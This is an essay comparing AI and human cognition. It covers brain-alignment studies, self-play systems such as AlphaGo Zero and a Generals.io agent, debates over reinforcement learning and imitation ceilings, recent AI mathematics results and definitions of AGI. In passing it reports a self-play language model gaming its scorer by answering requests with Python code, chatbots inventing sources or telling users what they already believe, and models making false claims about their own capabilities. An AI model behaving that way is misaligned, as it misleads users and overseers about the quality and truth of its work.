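Models could all resemble one another and still be unlike us, so comparing them with brains gives more direct evidence. For language, researchers usually have people listen to a story in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain, and run the same words through a model. They fit a formula that predicts activity in each small brain region from the model's representations, then test it on parts of the story they held back. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) uses another method, comparing which inputs the brain and the model represent as similar. The paper divides the resulting score by the highest score that such noisy recordings allow, and reports the result for the model's best layer. Choosing the best layer can inflate the score, as Gröger and colleagues found in comparisons between networks.

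Early results suggested that more capable models think more like people. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 models and found that larger ones, and those trained on more data, matched brain activity more closely. Among the 14 open models in *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025), training to follow instructions improved both task performance and the match with brain activity. However, *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) found that the match rises and falls during training.

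Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared hundreds of image classifiers with recordings from a part of the monkey brain that helps to recognise objects. More accurate classifiers predicted the neurons' activity better, up to a score of about 70% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Above that score, more accurate classifiers predicted it less well. They also relied less on the parts of a picture that people marked as important, and more on backgrounds and even watermarks. Training classifiers to use the regions that people use made them match the neurons better again, so the divergence is not inevitable.

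These unfamiliar strategies can draw on real information. Engineers can change a photograph so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a classifier mistakes a dog for a cat. Many researchers treated such adversarial examples as proof that classifiers had learned nothing deep. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a classifier put each in a randomly chosen category, then labelled each picture with that category. The labels looked like nonsense to people. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still recognised about 63% of unaltered pictures from ten categories, when guessing would give 10%. It must have learned from patterns that people cannot see but that help to tell dogs from cats. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this with how flight evolved separately in different animals, with different structures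 producing similar results but having different weaknesses.

A good match to brain activity doesn't establish a shared procedure either. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted activity across much of the brain in all three languages. If the models and the brain processed language through the same stages, early layers should best predict early brain regions, and later layers should best predict later regions. Yang and colleagues found little sign of this pattern. Representations that took account of context also didn't consistently beat a simple list that gives each word one fixed set of numbers. The match may arise mostly because brains and models both represent what words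 mean.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested whether resemblance to the brain matters for performance. They trained small language models to keep predicting text well while making their representations useless for predicting brain activity. Control models had the same training, but with the brain scans in the wrong order. On more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and reasoning, the models that no longer matched the brain did worse overall. The effect was clear for two families of models, but for GPT-2 it fell just short of significance with one set of scans, and with the other it was inconsistent. Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. Another explanation is that brain activity during reading depends on grammar and meaning, so a model that discards everything related to that activity also loses information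 it needs for the tests. In that case the models and the brain need the same information, but may process it differently.

### A model fitted to human choices

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is the most ambitious attempt to imitate human behaviour across many tasks. They took a language model, Llama 3.1, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than established psychological models did. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story in one task from spaceships to magic carpets. The extra training also made the model's internal representations better at predicting human brain activity, although the training data included no brain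 recordings.

Critics doubt that this amounts to a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had it complete experiments using a record of its own earlier choices, and its behaviour departed systematically from people's. Predicting a person's next choice is easier when the record already contains that person's earlier choices. Centaur therefore behaves much like people within the kinds of experiment it learned from, but its memory lacks a limit that shapes much of human thought.

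### Driving without human examples

A system that learns without human examples shows how it behaves when nothing pushes it towards human habits. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play. Each car earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The roads, starting positions and destinations came from real traffic recorded by the company Waymo. Training covered about 63 years of simulated driving and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

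For a second version, they first trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, made up of 200 nine-second scenes. They then repeated the self-play, but added a penalty that grew as the car's action probabilities moved away from the imitator's:

total loss = self-play loss + λ × D(imitator, car)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ was 0.075. The imitator alone completed only 37% of test scenes. The test placed one trained car in each of 10,000 new scenes, where the other road users repeated their recorded movements. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested, for comparison, a leading system that learned by imitating the full Waymo data, about 52 days of driving.

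| | Self-play only | Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving | Imitation of 52 days of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions the car caused | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Similarity to human driving (0 to 1) | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

Pure self-play produced capable drivers with habits that did not suit human traffic. They drove very fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, which works when every other driver is a copy of the same system. Adding human data cut the collisions a car caused by two thirds and made it more likely to keep its distance and give way. But the share of scenes it completed without any collision or departure from the road rose only from 96.7% to 96.8%, because it left the road more often. The other road users were recordings that could not react to the car, so the study doesn't establish how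 either version would do among live drivers. On 200 especially difficult scenes, versions with human data still caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time.

The imitation system drove most like people but caused more than twice as many collisions as the car that had learned from 30 minutes of human driving. So human-likeness and competence are separate even in driving, where they overlap a good deal. Human habits helped because the task involved other people. They would probably matter less to a system that designs antennas, and AlphaGo Zero needed no human games to learn Go.

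### Narrow channels and compact models

Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argues that our limited ability to communicate partly shapes how we think. He estimates that speech carries about 2,000 bits a minute. A gigabit network link carries 60 billion, thirty million times as much. Our brains compute far more than we can express, so a speaker has to choose a few words and rely on the listener to fill in the rest. "The bridge is icy" is a useful warning only to someone who already knows about bridges, tyres and why a friend would mention it. Lawrence says this is why we need compact models of the world and of each other. Machines can send each other raw sensor readings or a complete copy of what they have learned, so they may never need such models.

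The argument gives a good reason why machines that mostly deal with other machines might think differently from us. It applies less well to language models, because their training data consist of these compressed human messages, and predicting the next sentence often requires working out what the writer left unsaid. Even with a fast network connection, a machine that cannot store every situation in advance also has a reason to form compact models, because it has to find regularities that carry over to new situations.

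### Whether human-like thought is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues make the more drastic argument that no practical method can learn human-like cognition from data. In their formal problem, an engineer can draw examples of how people behave in different situations, and must find a program of limited size that responds in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. They prove that a method that always solved this problem efficiently could also distinguish data that a short program fits perfectly from data on which no program of reasonable size does better than guessing. That second problem is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists know of no method that solves every case efficiently, and most believe none exists. On this view, present AI systems that seem human-like are decoys.

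Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. It allows the situations and behaviours to follow almost any pattern, including patterns designed to be hard to learn, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is among the hard ones. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like" and would have to account for the biases of actual learning methods, which favour some solutions over others and may suit the data people produce.

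Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive. The proof uses nothing specific to people, so the same reasoning would imply that learning to recognise handwritten digits is intractable, yet neural networks have done this well since the 1990s. A result about the hardest possible cases is weak evidence about a particular case until someone shows that it is a hard one.

Even if the proof were sound, its conclusion would not rule out a capable machine that is unlike us, because it concerns programs that must reproduce human behaviour from examples. A machine that learns by trying things and receiving a score has different information and a different goal, and it can succeed with behaviour that no person would produce. Van Rooij and colleagues could try to extend the proof by replacing "human-like" behaviour with "successful" behaviour. But the extended version would face the same objection, since planning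 and scheduling are also NP-hard in general, and airlines still schedule their crews.

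## How a system can learn past human examples

A system that only copies people seems unlikely to outdo them. Some game-playing programs have avoided this limit by learning from the results of their own games, without training on any human moves. Language models are first trained on human writing, so it is harder to tell how far they can go beyond it.

### Learning Go from the rules

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. The next year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

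AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which receives a board position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, either playing on one of the board's 361 points or passing. The other, v, estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's adjustable numbers are random at first, and so are its early moves.

The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position, always choosing the move a with the highest value of

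Q(a) + k P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average win estimate from earlier simulations that tried the move, and P(a) is the network's probability for it. N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total for all moves from that position, and k controls how much the search explores. Suppose k is 1 and N is 100. One move has a probability of 0.5 and an average estimate of 0.10 after 80 tries, so it scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. Another has a probability of 0.1 and an average estimate of 0.05 after four tries, so it scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.25, and the program tries it next. The search therefore spends most of its simulations on promising moves but still tries others.

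A simulation ends when it reaches a position new to the search. The network evaluates this position, and the program averages the result into Q for every move that led there. After 1,600 simulations, the share that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do, because the search has looked ahead. The program uses π to pick its move, and plays both sides this way until the game ends.

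The rules determine the winner, which gives every position in the game a result, z, of +1 or −1 for the player whose turn it was. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the win estimate. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.64. The second term is the same kind of error that language models are trained to minimise, but with the search's probabilities as the target. The last term penalises large values of the network's adjustable numbers, θ, to discourage memorising. A better network makes the search stronger, which provides better targets for training the network, and the cycle repeats.

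The first version played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that program 100–0 in a match. A larger version trained for 40 days and 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had first learned from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network, although the self-taught program was the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use but eventually chose previously unknown variations over them, and some of the moves it failed to predict were probably worse than the ones it chose.

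Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from searching during play. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the final network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Its designers also helped by supplying the rules and the scoring method, choosing a network suited to a grid, and using the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value.

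The same method worked for other games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied a version called AlphaZero to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, then won a 100-game match against it with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine. The four-hour figure is a little misleading, however, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games at once, and one chip would have needed more than two years.

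AlphaZero's method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### A game with hidden information

Go and chess players can see the whole board, but the online strategy game Generals.io hides most of the map. Each player commands an army on a grid and tries to capture the opponent's base, called a general. Players see only their own territory and the cells next to it, so they have to guess where the enemy is, and they can bluff. Both sides move at once, every half second.

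*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained to play this game, starting from random play. The agent received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and nothing for intermediate successes such as gaining territory. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. Over two months on the public ranking, the agent was first in all ten weekly tables. It beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The second result is weaker evidence, because a player of equal strength would do at least as well in about 3% of such 50-game series.

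An earlier agent by two of the same researchers had started by imitating expert games and received rewards for intermediate progress. It reached only the top 25, and the new agent won 22 of 23 games against it, losing one to a connection failure. This shows that human examples weren't needed, but it doesn't prove that they held the earlier agent back, since the new one also had a far faster simulator.

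The new agent needed help to get started. A player moving at random almost never finds and captures a distant general, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. Straka and colleagues began training with the two generals two to six steps apart, and moved them further apart as the agent improved.

### What self-play needs

All these systems had a simulator and a clear score, and could repeat the task quickly. The Generals.io simulator can run up to 42.8 million turns a second on one processor. That many turns would take about eight months at the game's normal speed. A person who played ten games of Go a day would need more than 1,300 years to play the 4.9 million games that the first version of AlphaGo Zero played.

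Few valuable tasks meet all three conditions. A drug trial has a fairly clear result, but it takes years and puts patients at risk. Other tasks, such as writing a good novel, have no clear score. Even in a game, self-play teaches a system only about the situations it meets while playing itself, and people have found strategies that defeat superhuman Go programs.

The clearest cases of a bypass in route, where a system becomes superhuman without human examples, are therefore narrow. The self-taught cars described earlier also learned from a score, but they needed some human data to fit in better with human traffic. Developers have so far started with human text when building systems that handle a broad range of tasks.

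### Whether imitation sets a ceiling

A model that imitates people can outperform all the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to predict the next character in records of chess games from the website Lichess. The models received neither the rules nor a view of the board. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The first two reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was therefore rated about 500 points above the best players in its data, a lead that means winning roughly 19 games in 20.

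A model can outplay the players it learns from because different players make different mistakes. Suppose each player finds the best move in some position 40% of the time, and otherwise makes one of ten mistakes, each 6% of the time. A model that copies these proportions will also find the best move 40% of the time. But if it always plays the most common move, it will be right every time.

Developers use a setting called temperature to control how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it predicts for that move, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that a model at temperature 1 cannot do better than the best person it learned from. Their chess models outperformed the players in the training data only at low temperatures.

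A majority vote removes individual mistakes but not shared ones. If 60% of players make the same mistake, the most common move is the wrong one. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. All their models also remained far below the best human players and AlphaZero. A model can therefore surpass the people it imitates, but perhaps not by much if they all make the same mistakes.

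Language models have other ways to surpass the people who wrote their training text. One model can combine knowledge of chemistry, law and Portuguese, which few of those people could. Some texts also record facts that their authors could not have predicted, such as laboratory measurements and election results. A model that predicted these well would exceed the knowledge of the people who recorded them, although training on text is not guaranteed to produce such a model.

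### New reasoning or better aim

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives language models new reasoning abilities or only makes them use their existing ones more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training using a measure called pass@k. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance of solving the problem is

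1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an untrained model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. On average, it solves 2% of them with one attempt per problem and more than 99% with 256. If training raises its chance to 90% on eight of the problems and reduces it to zero on the other two, it solves an average of 72% with one attempt, but can never solve more than 80%, however many attempts it makes.

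Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models, called base models, did better when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one comparison, a base model solved about 9% more of the problems when each model had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this advantage. When the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard questions from one set, they found a valid chain of reasoning for 24. Unlike this training, learning from the outputs of a stronger model could give a model new reasoning patterns.

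*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) describes two further findings on this side. Karan and Du matched the results of reinforcement learning without training the base model further, by repeatedly resampling its answers and favouring those to which the model assigned high probability. Venhoff and colleagues found that base models already contain internal patterns associated with reasoning steps, and that later training mostly teaches the model when to use them.

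Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can also increase the number of problems a model can solve. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), the number of problems a trillion-parameter model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success rate on the first attempt kept rising. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through their training on text. Models that first studied worked solutions became more reliable but could not solve more problems within 32 attempts. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning improved on both measures, perhaps because they had to find solutions for themselves.

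A fall in pass@k can also hide new abilities. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that after ordinary training a model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems its base model had solved, but could solve 5.4% that were new. A modified method reduced the loss to 2.8% and raised the gain to 6.3%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found that during training models became able to solve some problems the base model could not. It attributes the losses to continued practice with problems the model can already solve, which narrows the range of its attempts. These results suggest that some of the narrowing Yue and colleagues found comes from the training method and could be reduced.

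The results also depend on the task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that a long training run called ProRL kept extending what a model could do on some difficult coding tasks but stopped making progress on others. According to the survey, standard reinforcement learning cannot produce an output whose initial probability is exactly zero.

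That limit excludes very little, because language models normally give every word at least a tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so they limited the number of attempts to what is practical for researchers. AlphaGo Zero's first network also gave some probability to every legal move, so its best games were "already there" in the same sense. How likely a solution was before training therefore matters more than whether it was possible.

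Small improvements in reliability can have large effects on long tasks. If a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes about one proof in a million. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it completes more than a third. The model could already get each step right some of the time, but anybody using it would reasonably say that it had gained an ability.

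The base model still matters, because training has nothing to reinforce if no attempt ever succeeds. A model facing a very hard problem is like the Generals.io agent searching for a distant base. One remedy is to start with easier problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can train a model to do things its base model could not.

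### From human data to experience

Genewein and colleagues say that models are growing faster than the supply of new human text that would improve them. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. Developers can instead use extra computation to search among many attempts or check them, then train the next model on the best. AlphaGo Zero learned in much the same way from the results of its searches.

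David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation can make AI competent at many things but probably cannot make it superhuman at many of the most important ones. Existing human data does not contain theorems and technologies that have yet to be discovered. They expect AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience, and eventually to generate far more data this way than people have.

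One example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, so human examples made up about a thousandth of the total.

Silver and Sutton propose systems that learn continuously over months or years, whereas most current systems start each conversation afresh. The proposed systems would act in the world through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as conversation. Their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions, and they might reason by means other than human language.

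The change in rewards matters most for surpassing human ability. Today people often rate a model's answer before anybody has tried it. Silver and Sutton say this puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the model cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. For example, an expert might reject a strange recipe for a cake that people would love. A reward based on how the cake tastes still depends on people, but it measures the result of following the recipe.

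Such rewards are easy to find for cakes but harder for larger goals. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system trying to limit global warming could use measurements of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide levels respond slowly, and to everything humanity does, so the system could learn almost nothing from them about the effect of one decision. They also suggest exam results, but these can improve when a tutor coaches pupils for the exam without teaching them the subject. Silver and Sutton propose that users correct the reward when it goes wrong, which would probably help but relies on users noticing the problem.

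An experiment with self-play in language shows how much the results depend on the scoring. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one small language model play two roles. As the challenger, it wrote instructions meant to be hard for it to follow, and as the solver, it tried to follow them. A second model scored the answers. Trained this way, without any examples, the small model won 40.6% of comparisons against its original version, almost the same as the 40.9% won by a model trained on existing instructions. Because some comparisons are ties, the original model would win about a third of comparisons against itself.

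However, some of these runs degenerated. In one common failure, the solver answered most requests with Python code because the scoring model happened to reward it. Kuba and colleagues fixed this by adding a second score for general quality. The original language model assigned this score using criteria they had written. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so the score cannot drift in this way.

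Sutton and Silver have both continued to pursue the idea. Sutton presented it in a talk recorded in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). The funding indicates that investors take the idea seriously, but not that learning from experience will work as well outside games and mathematics.

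### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argues that computation alone cannot discover fundamentally new concepts, because that takes an agent that has experiences and can connect symbols with physical reality. People invented concepts such as force and causality by observing the world, while language models learn them from human writing. If he is right, AI might combine human concepts faster than any person without ever adding to them. Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, call this hypothesis the abstraction barrier.

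Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think that without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism, the model would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. Silver and Sutton similarly argue that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that it would need evidence from the world to learn better.

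The thought experiment is less decisive than it sounds because its test is too hard. No person who had read only pre-Newtonian books could have worked out general relativity either. That took more than two centuries of work by many people, with new instruments and experiments. A fairer test would be whether the model could take one step, such as finding Newton's law of gravitation from the astronomical measurements available in his time. If it failed even with those measurements, the barrier would seem much more likely to be real.

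AlphaGo Zero is a partial counterexample. It learned about influence, territory and capturing races from the rules alone, along with strategies that people had not thought of. The Generals.io agent also formed something like a concept of its own. After first contact with the enemy, but before the agent had seen the enemy's general, one part of its network focused on the right area of the map 32% of the time, against 1.6% by chance. Nobody had directly trained it to locate the general. Lerchner could reply that people had already turned both games into neat symbols, and that the hard part is finding useful symbols in unorganised sights, sounds and measurements.

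Even if the barrier exists, learning from the world might overcome it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may have to form concepts from raw sensor data and test them by experiment. Progress would then depend partly on the speed of experiments, because chemical and biological processes take time. They also think that very large groups of AI systems could become superintelligent even if no single system passes the barrier.

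### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for results beyond human examples, because a system can't copy a proof that doesn't exist yet. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a well-chosen square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the maximum number of pairs is below n^(1+δ) for all sufficiently large n.

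In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* A model that only repeated the views in its training data would have been more likely to support the conjecture.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the papers included proofs that a computer can check, according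 to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026).

Another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. The conjecture said that any space that can be continuously deformed into the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases or corners. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that cannot be matched smoothly. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

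These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. They also make the dispute about reinforcement learning less important to whether AI can pass the human level. If such training gives models new reasoning abilities, those abilities have led to new theorems. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, models trained largely on human text already had the abilities needed to prove theorems that no person had proved.

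Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning, because a computer can check a formal proof and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Much the same conditions made self-play successful in Go. Success in mathematics is therefore only limited evidence that AI will do as well in biology, where an experiment may take months and its result may be unclear.

The results are also weaker evidence that AI can invent new concepts than that it can prove new theorems. People posed Erdős's problem and the Poincaré conjecture, using concepts that people had already invented. John Milnor discovered the first exotic spheres, in seven dimensions, in 1956. A model that constructs one in four dimensions has answered a famous question about a concept that came from people.

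The proofs might still contain new concepts. A long proof often needs its own definitions, and some may turn out to be useful elsewhere. Lean can check that a proof follows from its definitions, but not whether a definition is worth keeping, which can take mathematicians a long time to find out. Évariste Galois used groups around 1830 to study which equations can be solved by a formula, but other mathematicians took decades to treat groups as a basic part of their subject. If researchers began using a concept from an AI's proof to solve unrelated problems, that would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier in mathematics. It would still leave open whether AI can find new concepts in raw observations of the physical world, as Lerchner's argument requires.

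## Whether a system must pass through the human level

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name, released in September 2026, helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240. The same model sometimes misreads simple photographs. It is hard to say whether such a system is above or below the human level, and therefore when, or whether, it passed that level.

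### Many skills, many dates

If ability lay on one smooth scale, a system that started below people and ended above them would have to equal them at some point. The same holds for each separate skill, but the system need not match people in every skill at the same time. Similarly, a hiker who crosses a field from the south-west corner to the north-east corner must cross the lines that divide it into north and south halves and into east and west halves, but need not pass through the centre, where those lines meet.

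Suppose a typical person has level 1 in each of three skills, measured by, say, tasks completed per day. A machine's level in each skill doubles every year, reaching 1 in year 2 for skill A, year 5 for B and year 12 for C. In year t its levels are 2^(t−2), 2^(t−5) and 2^(t−12). The year in which it becomes human-level overall depends on how we combine these levels.

| Rule for "human-level overall" | Year reached | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C |
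|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average is 1 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| Most skills are at least 1 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.008 |
| Geometric average is 1 | 6.3 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| Every skill is at least 1 | 12 | 1,024 | 128 | 1 |

The geometric average is the cube root of the product of the three levels. It equals 1 when the three exponents sum to zero, at t = (2 + 5 + 12)/3. The four dates span nearly nine years, and the machine does not have anything like a person's mix of abilities on any of them. Genewein and colleagues use a version of the second rule, defining AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They accept that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many of them.

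The example works because the three crossing dates are far apart. If the machine reached the human level of 1 in years 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, its levels would stay within 15% of each other, and it would briefly have a nearly human profile. Logic alone therefore shows only that a system could bypass the human level in profile. Whether real systems do so depends on how uneven their abilities are. Developers also release models in separate versions, so a skill could go from half the human level to twice the human level from one version to the next.

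### Strict AGI and savant systems

Schneider (2024), a philosopher, makes a similar argument in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*. In what she calls the Standard View, developers first build an AGI, which then improves itself until it is superintelligent. This view usually treats an AGI as a machine whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. Schneider calls such a machine a "strict AGI" because she thinks general intelligence requires much less. By her standard, dogs and octopuses have general intelligence, since they combine information from several senses and respond flexibly to new situations. Chatbots also have general intelligence by this looser standard.

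She calls current chatbots savant systems, meaning systems that combine extreme abilities with serious deficits. A chatbot can write ten pages in seconds, but it may invent a source or tell users whatever they already believe. To become a strict AGI, it would have to lose both its deficits and its advantages, and no company would slow down a product to satisfy a definition. Developers would more likely fix the deficits and keep the strengths. The system could then become superintelligent without ever being a strict AGI.

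Some of the deficits seem repairable. Schneider suspected that inventing facts was part of the nature of language models. One kind of invention is a model's false claims about its own capabilities. On an internal OpenAI test for such claims, the error rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

Her argument succeeds against strict AGI, which requires a machine to share our limits. It doesn't affect the more common definition, on which an AGI does everything at least as well as a person. A machine that greatly exceeds people at everything also meets that definition, and if its skills rise smoothly, there must be a first day when it meets it. In the example, this day comes in year 12, when the machine is 1,024 times as good as a person at skill A. If superintelligence means a level of at least 10 in every skill, it follows 3.3 years later, because the machine's weakest skill,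 C, needs that long to grow tenfold.

### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider but go further. They compare progress in AI with climbing a mountain, but deny that there is a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. If intelligence had a single scale, every climber would have to pass the three-quarter mark, though they could take different paths.

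One of their reasons is that people change the standard once machines meet it, as happened with chess. Another is that any formula for combining skills is arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model might give it a very different number. They also see no principled reason to use humans as the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at some human skills, such as spelling. The table above shows the second problem on a small scale. The Legg–Hutter measure has the same problem because its weights depend on the choice of reference machine.

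Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a blunter version of this objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog The Technium in 2017. He called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept and pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. He also argued, as Goldfeder and colleagues later did, that trade-offs favour specialised minds over broad ones. After 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

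The objection is much stronger against "human-level" than against "superhuman". A machine that is better than a person at every skill comes out ahead however we weight the skills, so we can call it superhuman without a single scale. In the example, every rule places the machine below people before year 2 and above them after year 12. The rules give different results only in the ten years between, so without a single scale the human level is a long period that has an end but no clear middle.

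The point about trade-offs holds for systems of the same size and cost. A firm with ten accountants and ten lawyers can be better at both accounts and contracts than a firm with one of each. Kevin Kelly would need to explain why a larger machine could not be better than a person at everything. The shortage of all-purpose machines in past industry is only weak evidence for this, since few manufacturers wanted one.

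The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a different objection in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency in a single factor called g. Pinker accepts that g is useful for comparing people but thinks it is irrelevant to machines. He compared it with a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines often have good sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works or help anyone design a "supervehicle". He added that if superintelligence meant very high scores on IQ tests, it would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

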